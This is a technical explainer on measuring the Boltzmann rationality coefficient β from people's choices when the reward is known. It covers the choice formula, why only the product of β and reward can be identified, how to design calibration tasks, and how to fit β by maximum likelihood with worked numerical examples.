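# Estimating Boltzmann rationality coefficients from human choices on tasks with known rewards

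## What the rationality coefficient measures and why the reward must be known

People usually choose one of the better options available to them, but not always. The Boltzmann-rational model is a standard mathematical description of this behavior. It gives each option a probability that grows exponentially with the option's reward, a number for how good the option is. A single parameter, the rationality coefficient β, sets how fast the probability grows. Someone with a β of zero chooses at random, and someone with an infinite β always picks the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites uses of the model in psychology, economics and artificial intelligence.

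AI researchers use the Boltzmann model mostly for reward learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. To estimate β, an experimenter instead tells the person what to aim for and measures how reliably their choices follow that aim. The reward must be known because choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person from one with a lot at stake.

### The choice formula

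Take a choice set, meaning all the options the model assumes the person was choosing among. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of c and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The exponential turns each reward, which may be negative, into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. With only two options the formula reduces to a function of the reward gap, the difference in reward between them. If the gap is Δ, the person takes the better option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). For a gap of 1 this gives:

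| β | Temperature (1/β) | Odds on the better option | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

At β = 0 the reward has no influence, and the person is equally likely to choose either option. At this reward gap, a person with a β of 0.5 chooses wrongly nearly four times in ten. A person with a β of 1 is still fairly unreliable, making more than one error in every four choices, while at β = 5 the error rate falls to about one in 150.

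The size of the gap matters as much as β does. Someone with β = 1 takes the better option 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative that includes a flat rate of random answers. The person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 in 90% of cases and answers at random in the rest, however large the gap is.

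Many authors use the temperature, 1/β, instead of β, so a high temperature means noisy choice. The term comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in each of its energy states. Notation varies, which causes confusion. Economists often write the coefficient as μ and call it the scale parameter. In work on dynamic choice, β is often the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. In language model training, it is often the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

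### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the model its classic justification in 1959. He required that the relative odds of two options not depend on what else is on offer, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows how a version of this condition leads to the exponential. Suppose the odds of one option against another depend only on the reward gap, through some increasing function ψ. With three options a, b and c, the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c must equal the odds of a against c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂) for any two gaps. Only exponentials satisfy this, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. The argument gives the form of the formula but not the value of β. It also needs at least three options, because with only two, any increasing function of the gap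 would satisfy the condition, and the exponential form is then more of a convention.

The formula can also be derived from noise in how a person perceives rewards. Suppose the person perceives each option's reward with a random error and chooses the option that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities exactly match the formula, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain. The temperature is then the spread of the errors, measured in units of reward.

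Economists call the model conditional logit, after McFadden's (1972) working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. His survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) discusses Luce's model alongside the economists' own. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called conditional logit the most widely used method for data on choices among several alternatives, but objected that the independence condition was quite unrealistic in many situations.

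The Boltzmann model entered artificial intelligence through inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from observed behaviour. Early methods assumed that the person acted optimally. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combined evidence from the person's actions with prior knowledge to infer a probability distribution over possible rewards, using the Boltzmann form with a fixed coefficient. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) described Boltzmann-rationality with a fixed β as the common way to model human planning. In such tasks, the "reward" of an action is its value, which includes both the immediate reward and the rewards expected to follow.

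### Why choices alone fix only a product

In the formula, β always multiplies a reward. If three routes are worth 0, 1 and 3 points to a person with β = 1, the formula gives choice probabilities of 4.2%, 11.4% and 84.4%. Doubling every reward, to 0, 2 and 6, and halving β to 0.5 leaves the products of β and reward at 0, 1 and 3. The probabilities therefore stay the same, so no amount of choice data can distinguish the two cases.

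Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) note in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game. Pitis concludes that any claim about the "right" temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the reward scale.

Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, since only differences between options affect choice. This ambiguity is separate from the ambiguity of scale and does not affect the estimate of β, because the differences stay the same. In tasks with many steps, a wider range of changes to the rewards leaves behaviour the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of such reward functions, which differ by terms that depend on the states a person leaves and enters. Stating the full reward function removes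 both this ambiguity and the ambiguity of scale.

Researchers who do not know the reward can still get a number for β by adopting a convention. Economists set the scale to 1, though the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's course slides on *Multinomial logit* warn that an unidentifiable parameter is still there. For rewards that are weighted sums of several features, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to one. If the data give 3 and 1 as the products of β and the weights for two features, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the temperature, 1/β, is 1/4. Virk and colleagues instead fix the length of the weight vector.

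These conventions are good enough for learning the relative importance of the features. They are much less useful for measuring how noisy a person is, because the estimate depends on the scale the analyst assumed. Virk and colleagues show that an error in the assumed length of the weight vector causes a proportional error in the temperature. In their simulated game the true length is 5 and the true temperature is 2, so an analyst who assumed a length of 1 would estimate a temperature of 0.4. The direction of the weights would be unaffected, but the estimate of rationality would be off by a factor of five.

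The same problem arises when comparing people. If one person's choices depend twice as strongly on the features as another's, the first person may choose more carefully or may care more about those features. Hess and Train (2017) make a related objection to the many economics papers that claim to have measured differences in scale between people. They argue that the data cannot separate these differences from other differences in what people want.

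A stated reward lets an experimenter separate the rationality coefficient β from the size of the reward gap between options. Suppose a person takes the better of two options in 73 of 100 trials. The odds are 73 to 27, and the natural logarithm of those odds, 0.99, estimates β times the gap. If the experimenter has told the person that the options differ by one point, β is about 1 per point. If the stated gap had been ten points, the same choices would give a β of about 0.1 per point. Without a stated gap, the choices give only an estimate of the product, not of β itself. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, call the stated reward a calibration reward, and Kaufmann and colleagues regard one as necessary for estimating the coefficient. Fixing the reward scale by convention would also yield a value for β, but only by deciding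 in advance what the experimenter set out to measure.

Knowing the reward matters even more if β can vary from question to question. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers comparisons in which each pair of options has its own multiplier, reflecting how much attention the person pays. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, each with log-odds of 1, then reward gaps of 1 and 1 with multipliers of 1 and 1 fit perfectly, but so do gaps of 1 and 10 with multipliers of 1 and 0.1. Any set of rewards that ranks the options in the observed order will fit, given suitable multipliers, so fixing the overall scale of the rewards is no longer enough to determine the multipliers. With stated rewards, the experimenter can calculate each multiplier by dividing the pair's log-odds by its reward gap, provided the person has no habitual leaning towards one answer apart from its reward.

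### The unit of β

Since β times a reward must be a pure number, the unit of β is one over the unit of reward. A coefficient of 2 per dollar equals 0.02 per penny. Rescaling rewards in software is a common source of error. If an analyst divides all rewards by 50 before fitting, the fitted β will be fifty times larger than the value per original point, and the analyst must convert it back before comparing it with other estimates.

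A β reported without its reward scale does not show how rational the participants were. A value of 1 means near-random choice in a task where the reward gaps between options are around 0.1, and near-perfect choice in one where they are around 10. Two laboratories that score the same maze from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 should expect coefficients that differ by a factor of 100 for the same participants, if the participants treat both versions as the same task. It helps to also report β times a typical reward gap, which has no unit and can be converted directly into an error rate.

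### Why anyone wants the number

A system that learns rewards from people uses β to determine how much to trust each choice they make. Suppose a robot's software assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about its user's reward, that route A is better than route B by one unit and that B is better by one unit. When the user picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 62% with an assumed β of 0.5, 73% with a β of 1, and 99.3% with a β of 5. If the user's actual β is 0.5, they will pick the worse route 38% of the time, and a single such choice will lead software that assumes a β of 5 to assign 99.3% probability to the wrong hypothesis.

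Ghosal and colleagues prove the general result that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too low a β makes learning slower and more cautious, which is usually less harmful than assuming too high a β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in simulated grids with four levels of expert skill, from random to optimal. When data were scarce, its method did best with a β deliberately set below the true one.

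The answers take several forms. A demonstration is a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions, such as a path through a grid) that the person produces to show good behaviour. A comparison is the person's answer to which of two trajectories is better. A correction is a change the person makes to a trajectory that a machine is following or has proposed. A stop, or e-stop, is the person's choice of when a machine's trajectory should end. Jeon and colleagues showed that the choice formula can cover all these kinds of feedback, given a suitable choice set for each, such as two trajectories for a comparison or every possible trajectory for a demonstration.

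In practice, few systems measure β. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed and often heuristic value for every kind of feedback. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that most current Bayesian methods still need the designer to supply β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model training typically uses one constant for all annotators and comparisons. Its method instead sets a separate β between 0 and 1 for each answer, lower where a language model judges the answer likely to reflect a cognitive bias. These annotators were not given a stated reward, so the values rank the answers by trustworthiness but cannot be converted into error rates.

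Setting β to 1 is harmless when a system learns from a single source of feedback with a constant β and its learned reward can take any scale, because that scale adjusts to account for the true coefficient. It causes problems when the reward cannot rescale freely, either because the designer has limited its range or because several sources share it. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a coefficient of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. No single rescaling of the reward makes all three equal to 1, so a system that assumes they all are gives the demonstrations far too much weight relative to the comparisons. Choices alone could in principle reveal the hundredfold ratio between the demonstration and comparison coefficients, as long as both types of feedback follow the same reward, but estimating the coefficients themselves requires telling the person what the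 reward is.

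## Setting up a task in which the person's reward is known

The choice formula assumes that the person chooses by the same reward values the analyst puts into it. Telling the person the reward does not ensure this, because they must also understand it, accept it as their aim, and be able to see the facts that determine what each option earns. If any of these conditions fails, some choices will go against the stated reward for reasons other than carelessness. The fit has only one parameter, β, to account for these choices, so they usually lower its estimate.

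### How misunderstandings pass for noise

Suppose a participant has a true β of 1 per point and answers comparisons in which the reward gap is always 2 points. They pick the better option 88% of the time. Now suppose they misread a rule, so that the worse option looks better to them on a quarter of the questions. They answer as carefully as before, but their agreement with the stated reward drops to 69% and the fitted β drops to 0.40.

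A participant who understands the rules may still have a different aim. If they pick the more scenic path on a quarter of the questions, and scenery has nothing to do with points, agreement falls to 79% and the fitted β to 0.65. Hidden facts do the same damage. If an obstacle lies off the visible part of the map in a quarter of the questions, so that the two paths look equal, the participant has to guess and the fit again gives 0.65. (An unstated aim that happens to favour the higher-scoring options pushes β up instead.)

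The estimate does not identify the cause of low agreement, because reversing the answers to a quarter of the questions lowers agreement as much as guessing at random on half of them. Errors are worth tabulating by question type before fitting anything, since a participant who has misread one rule will do badly on the questions where that rule matters and well elsewhere.

### Paying for points

To test theories of how markets work, experimental economists needed to know what each trader stood to gain from a deal. In *Experimental economics*, Vernon Smith (1976) set out the standard solution, induced value theory, which he had developed in the 1960s. The experimenter pays people according to what they do, so that money replaces whatever else they might have wanted from the task.

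The theory requires that people prefer more money to less when all else is equal. Their pay must also depend on their choices, through a rule they know and understand, so a flat fee for turning up does not count. The pay must be large enough to outweigh what they dislike about the task, such as boredom or the effort of thinking.

Small payments often don't make it worthwhile to think carefully. Someone who values their time at $15 an hour gives up about 4 cents by thinking for ten seconds. If each point pays one cent and the options differ by one point, choosing the better option earns only one extra cent, so a quick guess is sensible. A fit based only on points would give a low β for these guesses.

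Paying for points also affects the measured coefficient, because a coefficient per point depends on what a point is worth to the person. The same participant may show a higher β at ten cents a point than at one cent. If the people who later use the system earn a flat fee or nothing, a coefficient measured under generous bonuses will probably overstate how reliable they are. Anyone reporting a β from a paid task should therefore include the pay rate and the reward scale.

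### Teaching the reward and checking that people learned it

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants a reward function before asking them to compare trajectories. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements.) The task was a delivery game on a grid. Each move deducted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin added 1 point and a roadblock deducted 1. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep deducted 50, and either one ended the game.

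Participants learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps, each of which introduced one or two ideas. After the comparisons, a survey tested their understanding. Some questions were about facts, such as what happens when the van runs into a house. Others were about trade-offs, such as whether hitting a roadblock is ever a good choice (it sometimes is). The trade-off questions are more useful for calibration, because a person can memorise the rewards and penalties without being able to weigh one against another.

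The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on the survey or who ever preferred a path ending at a sheep to one that did not. Although the game was simple, these rules removed 19 of 49 participants from one experiment and 33 of 60 from another. Participants earned a flat fee set at about $15 an hour, so only the instructions gave them a reason to aim for a high score.

Exclusions on this scale are a problem for anyone calibrating β. Removing people who fail a test of understanding is reasonable, although the resulting β then describes only people who would pass. The sheep rule is harder to justify, because it removes people for making a mistake, and mistakes are what β measures. A Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 0.05 per point who fully understood the task would still choose the worse of two paths 50 points apart about 8% of the time, so dropping people for such mistakes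 inflates the average β.

A safer approach is to test participants' understanding before the measured choices begin, using questions that are excluded from the fit, and to explain again whatever they got wrong. The calibrator should also fix the pass mark in advance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose theirs by looking at a histogram of the scores, which was adequate for comparing groups but would give a calibrator too much room to influence the result.

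### What training does to the measurement

Even when a participant knows every reward and penalty in the game, it may be unclear how much a short trajectory is worth. Suppose the van is six squares from the destination, on ordinary road. On path A, it drives three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin on the last of them, for a total of −2. On path B, it drives three squares towards the destination, for a total of −3. Path A's total is one point higher so far, but the best final score still possible is 40 after path A and 45 after path B.

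A path's partial return is the sum of the points earned along it, and most reward-learning systems assume that people compare paths by partial return. People might instead judge a path by its regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best possible play. Path A has a regret of 5 and path B has none, so a participant who judges by regret with a β of 1 per point will choose path B 99.3% of the time. An analyst who scores the paths by partial return will count nearly all of those choices as errors and would fit a negative β to questions like this one.

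Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to know whether they could move people towards whichever rule an algorithm assumes, without changing the reward itself. They ran three main experiments and two follow-ups, each with a control group and with participants assigned to groups at random:

- In the display experiment, the screen showed each path's partial return or regret during the comparisons. The researchers did not tell participants to use it.
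- In the training experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities. They then practised on 18 comparisons, 12 of them with feedback, before answering 50 without feedback.
- In a follow-up, participants went through the same training and then answered questions about a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards.
- In the wording experiment, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).
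- A second follow-up tested wording in a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random place. Chance separates regret from a third quantity, the change in expected return, which judges a path by its points and by how promising the van's final position is.

The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the target rule, with no allowance for noise.

| Experiment | Target rule | Participants (treated / control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, treated |
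|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
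| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Wording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Wording, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Display and training both had large effects in the original game. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and in the original game it was statistically significant only for partial return. In the game with chance, the question meant to encourage people to think about expected return moved their answers significantly towards regret instead.

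The researchers also tested the Boltzmann version of each rule by trying 25 scalings of the stated reward and keeping the one that made the answers most probable, which amounts to a coarse fit of β. The results were much the same. In most cases, the rewards learned from the treated groups' answers were also better. The main exception was training on partial return, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of comparisons in which one path ends the game early. Adding 50 artificial answers of that kind improved the results.

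Most groups had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated each answer as a separate observation even though each person gave about 50, so the p-values look stronger than they should. In the training experiment, the trained groups also saw a question that named their rule ("which path has the highest score so far?"), while the control group was asked only for a preference, so some of the training effect may come from the question.

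The control groups' results matter most for calibration. These people had learned the reward function, yet their answers look almost random under partial return and moderately reliable under regret. An earlier study by Knox and colleagues also found that regret fits people's answers better. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than anything about the participants. If every comparison had the same reward gap, the rise from 53.7% to 75.5% agreement for partial return in the training experiment would multiply the fitted β by about 7.6, while the rise from 68.8% to 75.4% for regret would multiply it by only 1.4. The real gaps varied, so these ratios are rough.

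A calibrator who trains participants before measuring β should distinguish between two kinds of training. Teaching the prices and the controls makes the reward known, but teaching a method for scoring the options changes how people choose, so the measured β then applies only to people who have had the same training. If the eventual users will not be trained, measuring trained participants will probably overestimate the users' β.

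Training on one task also does not reliably carry over to the next. Participants trained on partial return applied it in the spaceship game, but those trained on regret followed it no more closely than the control group did. The regret-trained participants reported more difficulty focusing (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and less confidence in their calculations, and the researchers suspect fatigue. The control group also already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

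People can also follow a rule they do not fully agree with. In the training experiment, participants rated their agreement with partial return at 4.2 out of 7 and with regret at 6.3, but followed the two rules equally often. This is encouraging for calibration, where people have to adopt an aim for an hour but do not have to believe in it.

The simplest way to avoid the ambiguity is to choose options on which the rules agree. In a game without chance, partial return and regret give identical predictions when both trajectories start in the same place and run to the end. A calibrator who uses only such pairs does not need to teach participants a scoring rule.

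### Calibrating against known correct behaviour

Some researchers calibrate people against a known correct action instead of a known reward. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) did this in a driving simulator. Participants watched recordings of a car that was supposed to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. They turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered, although the car did not respond. A path planner and a controller calculated the correct wheel angle for each moment.

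The calibration set had sixteen recordings, some successful and some not. Participants used the first four for practice, which the researchers left out of the analysis. A neural network then learned from 76 people how each person's corrections differed from the correct ones. It summarised each person's style in a short list of numbers, which tracked whether they turned the wheel too far or too little and whether they reacted early or late.

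The researchers then recruited 42 new participants, who completed the same calibration tasks before teaching a simulated car. The network's adjustments improved the participants' corrections by 37.6% on the calibration tasks. When the car learned from adjusted corrections, it reached the ball 2.1 times as often as a car trained on the raw corrections with DAgger, a standard method in which a person corrects the learner as it drives.

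Fitting β to the same drivers would give a low value to one who always makes the correct turn half a second late, because a Boltzmann fit treats the late turns as poor choices. The learner would then trust this driver less. MIND MELD learns that the driver is late and corrects for it, which preserves the information in the late turns. However, it outputs a corrected steering angle rather than a probability, so it cannot replace β in a formula that weighs evidence about an unknown reward. To fit β from these recordings, an analyst would also have to specify how many points to deduct for each wrong angle, which MIND MELD does not need. MIND MELD needs data from many other people before it can adjust for a new one, whereas β can be fitted from a single person's choices.

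The two approaches share the assumption that the person accepts the experimenter's aim. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021), an earlier pilot with 34 participants and twelve recordings, acknowledges that the method assumes one optimal solution. Its example is a driver who prefers the scenic route to the fastest one. That preference looks like a mistake when measured against the shortest path.

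### Choices in the design

**Number of calibration rewards.** A single reward may happen to match what people would do anyway. For example, if it favours the shortest path, participants can score well out of habit, and the estimate of β is too high. If the reward conflicts with habit, the estimate is too low. Ghosal and colleagues used four randomly chosen calibration rewards with five questions under each, which averages out some of this bias. However, participants must learn each new reward. This is easy when only the points for each colour of square change, as in that study's grid tasks, and much harder when the rules change too. The fatigue in the spaceship game suggests that people should not be asked to learn too much in one session.

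The calibration task should use the same screen, controls and question wording as the later task. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) lists factors that may affect feedback quality, including the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training, and the person's knowledge and mental effort. The list is based on earlier research, not new measurements. The paper's open-source software collects ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations through one configurable interface, so researchers can run both tasks in the same program. If the interfaces differ, a difference in β between demonstrations and comparisons might reflect an awkward joystick in one study and clear buttons in another.

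If everyone gives demonstrations first and comparisons last, any difference between the two coefficients could come from practice or tiredness. Randomising the order for each participant, as Schrum and colleagues did for the three teaching methods in their 2022 study, removes this bias from the group average but not from one person's estimate. Alternating short blocks of each feedback type within a session is better for calibrating individuals.

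**Practice and feedback.** People improve as they learn a task, so a single β fitted to all their choices is an average that may not describe them at any particular moment. Participants should therefore practice first, and the experimenter should exclude the practice choices from the fit. During measurement, participants should not see whether each answer was right or how many points it earned. If payment depends on points, the experimenter can reveal the total at the end.

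The task can still display points in some forms. A list of point values that stays on screen helps people remember the reward without letting them learn from their results. Showing the total for each option usually goes too far, because the task then becomes reading two numbers, and the later task will not offer that help.

Even without feedback, people may change over longer periods. The 2022 MIND MELD study assumes that a person's style stays constant, but predicts in its discussion that styles will shift over longer use. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023) have the robot teach people to give better demonstrations. A coefficient measured before this teaching would no longer apply afterward.

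The designer must also choose the reward gaps, which largely determine how many answers the estimate needs.

### Rewards that cannot be handed over

Experimenters cannot assign some aims, such as liking a particular kind of film. They can pay someone to choose the film with the most car chases, but not to like it more. In a study of personal taste, the experimenter wants to learn about the person's own reward, so replacing it with a stated one changes the task. The experimenter can still measure how reliably someone follows a points system for films, but choosing by taste may be easier, since people do it every day, or harder, since tastes can be vague.

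Judgements of text raise a similar difficulty. Companies that train language models ask annotators which of two answers is more helpful or more honest, but nobody has a formula for how many points each answer is worth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that annotators have wide discretion in interpreting such principles. They also cite evidence that people change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. An annotator who does this has an aim the experimenter did not state, and the experimenter would count the resulting choices as noise when fitting the coefficient.

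The experimenter can instead ask questions with checkable answers, such as which of two solutions to an arithmetic problem is correct, and set the reward at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An annotator who picks the correct solution 90% of the time then has a β of about 2.2 per unit of reward.

That number is hard to interpret because an annotator who knows the answer to 80% of the questions, never slips on those and guesses on the rest will also score 90%. Their errors come entirely from missing knowledge, not from noise in choosing. Easier questions reduce this problem but make the task less like real annotation. And since every pair has the same reward gap, we cannot tell from the answers whether errors become rarer as the gap grows, as they should under the Boltzmann formula. Passages with different numbers of planted errors, each worth one point, would at least provide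 gaps of several sizes.

Checkable questions are still useful for finding inattentive annotators and for comparing annotators who have similar knowledge. They can't be used to estimate β for judgements of helpfulness or tone, because nothing fixes how many units of helpfulness equal one correct answer. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that, in practice, one could fit β to choices made under an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards. This removes the need to specify the reward, but it makes the scale ambiguous again.

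## Fitting the coefficient by maximum likelihood

Once a participant has answered questions under a stated reward, β is the only unknown in the choice formula. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of β that makes the participant's answers most probable. Ghosal and colleagues fit their coefficients this way.

Suppose a participant answers twenty comparisons. In ten of them, the better path is worth 1 point more than the worse one, and the participant picks it six times. In the other ten, the gap is 3 points, and the participant picks the better path nine times.

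### The log-likelihood and its matching condition

If the answers are independent of one another, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Analysts work with the logarithm of this product, which is a sum and peaks at the same β. For n choices it is

ℓ(β) = Σᵢ [ β rᵢ(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β rᵢ(c′)) ],

where cᵢ is the option the person chose in question i, rᵢ gives the rewards in that question, and the inner sum runs over every option c′ in its choice set.

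To find the peak, differentiate with respect to β. The first term leaves the reward of the chosen option. The second leaves the average reward of all the options, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them, which is the reward the model expects from that question. The slope is therefore

ℓ′(β) = Σᵢ [ rᵢ(cᵢ) − E(rᵢ) ],

with E(rᵢ) standing for the expected reward at that β. The slope is zero at the peak, so the estimate is the β at which the model's expected total reward equals the total the person obtained. If the person earned more than the model expects, a higher β fits better, and if they earned less, a lower one does.

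Only reward differences matter, so the worse path in each comparison can count as 0. The participant then obtained 6 × 1 + 9 × 3 = 33 points out of a possible 40. Writing σ(x) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the equation to solve is

33 = 10σ(β) + 30σ(3β).

The solution is β ≈ 0.664 per point. The table shows the model's predictions at this value and at some others.

| β | Expected correct, gap 1 (of 10) | Expected correct, gap 3 (of 10) | Expected total reward | Log-likelihood |
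|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | −13.86 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 30.8 | −10.25 |
| 0.664 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 33.0 | −10.08 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 35.9 | −10.62 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 38.7 | −15.29 |

At the estimate, the model's expected total reward equals the participant's total reward, but the expected number of correct answers can differ from the actual number. Here the expected number is 15.4, and the participant gave 15 correct answers.

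Two people who answer the same questions and earn the same total therefore get the same estimate, whichever questions they got wrong. Someone with nine right at gap 1 and eight right at gap 3 also earns 33 points, so their log-likelihood equals the first participant's at every value of β, although they answered 17 questions correctly. Fitting β separately at each gap gives different estimates for the two people. The first participant's are 0.41 at gap 1 and 0.73 at gap 3, while the second's are 2.20 and 0.46. A spread as wide as the second participant's suggests that a single β may not describe the person, though ten answers at each gap are too few to be sure.

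### The same equation from maximum entropy

Jeon and colleagues derive this condition without any data. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough, and assume that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by a fixed amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that shortfall. Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread, because any other would build in an extra assumption about the person.

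Maximising entropy with expected reward held fixed makes the logarithm of each option's probability equal to a constant plus β times its reward, which is the Boltzmann formula. Expected reward increases with β, so each shortfall from the maximum reward corresponds to exactly one value of β.

In a calibration, the shortfall comes from the data. The participant missed 7 of the 40 available points, an average of 0.35 per question. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the coefficient of the maximum-entropy model with the same average shortfall.

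The matching condition has a solution for almost any set of answers, including those of a person who does not follow the Boltzmann formula at all, so being able to fit β is no evidence that the model is right. Ghosal and colleagues rely on such a solution existing when they fit β to simulated people with systematic biases, such as ignoring later rewards. With unlimited data, the fitted β is the one whose choice probabilities are closest to the biased person's in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

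### Why there is only one peak

Differentiating the slope once more gives

ℓ″(β) = −Σᵢ Var(rᵢ),

where Var(rᵢ) is the variance of the reward in question i under the model's choice probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so the log-likelihood never curves upwards. Such a function is concave, and it cannot have two separate peaks with a dip between them. If at least one question offers options with different rewards, the curvature is strictly negative everywhere and there is at most one maximum. The maximum lies at a finite β whenever the person's total falls strictly between the worst and the best possible totals.

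Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, treat the general case, in which several unknown weights multiply several known quantities. Estimating β from known rewards is their simplest example. They give a condition on the data under which the log-likelihood is strictly concave and the estimate converges on the true value as choices accumulate. Taken literally, the condition accepts a set of questions in which both options are always worth 5 points, although such questions contain no information about β. Applying the condition to rewards measured relative to one of the options avoids this problem, because the fives become zeros.

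Reverdy and Leonard's framework also covers a coefficient that changes over the session in a known way. For example, the temperature might fall with the trial number t as ν / log t, a form they take from work on optimisation algorithms. Multiplying each reward by log t leaves 1/ν as the only unknown, so the problem is again concave with one parameter. This could suit participants who become steadier with practice, but the analyst has to assume the shape of the improvement because the fit estimates only its size.

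The proof of concavity requires rewards that do not depend on β. Comparisons of complete paths with stated points meet this requirement, but step-by-step models of demonstrations may not. Ghosal and colleagues score each move in a demonstration by its immediate reward plus what the same imperfect person can expect to earn afterwards. Because that expectation changes with β, concavity is no longer guaranteed. β is still a single number, so the analyst can compute the log-likelihood over a range of values and look for a second peak.

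### Finding the estimate

The equation for β rarely has a closed-form solution, but a computer solves it almost instantly. Bisection is the safest method. It starts with two values that bracket the answer, such as 0, where the example's expected total is 20, and 1, where it is 35.9. At the midpoint, 0.5, the expected total is 30.8, below the observed 33, so the estimate lies between 0.5 and 1. The next midpoint, 0.75, gives 33.9, above 33, so the estimate lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each step halves the interval, and ten steps narrow it to about 0.001.

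Newton's method is faster because it also uses the curvature. It divides the slope by the size of the curvature and moves β by the result. At β = 0 the slope is 33 − 20 = 13 and the size of the curvature is 25, so the first step moves β to 13/25 = 0.52. The next three steps move it to 0.647, 0.6637 and 0.6640.

Newton's method can fail from a bad starting point even though the log-likelihood is concave. At β = 3 the log-likelihood is almost a straight line, so the method overshoots, first to about −11 and then to more than 200,000. Starting at 0 avoids this for two-option comparisons with a positive estimate, because each step stops short of the peak. Good software also checks that every step improves the log-likelihood. Reverdy and Leonard used BFGS, a quasi-Newton routine that builds up an approximation to the curvature as it runs.

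A grid search works whatever the shape of the likelihood curve. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a grid of 25 scalings, which was enough to compare theories of how people judge paths. Someone who wants to estimate β itself should refine the grid around the best value and include zero and negative values, which the 25 positive scalings left out.

Large rewards can make the exponentials in the choice probabilities overflow. Participants in Ghosal and colleagues' user study earned 250 points for reaching the goal. At β = 3, the formula then includes exp(750), which is too large for standard double-precision arithmetic. Subtracting the largest reward in each choice set from every reward in that set before exponentiating prevents the overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

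### How precise the estimate is

The more sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, the more precisely the answers determine β, because nearby values fit much worse. The size of this curvature is the Fisher information, and the standard error of the estimate is about one over its square root.

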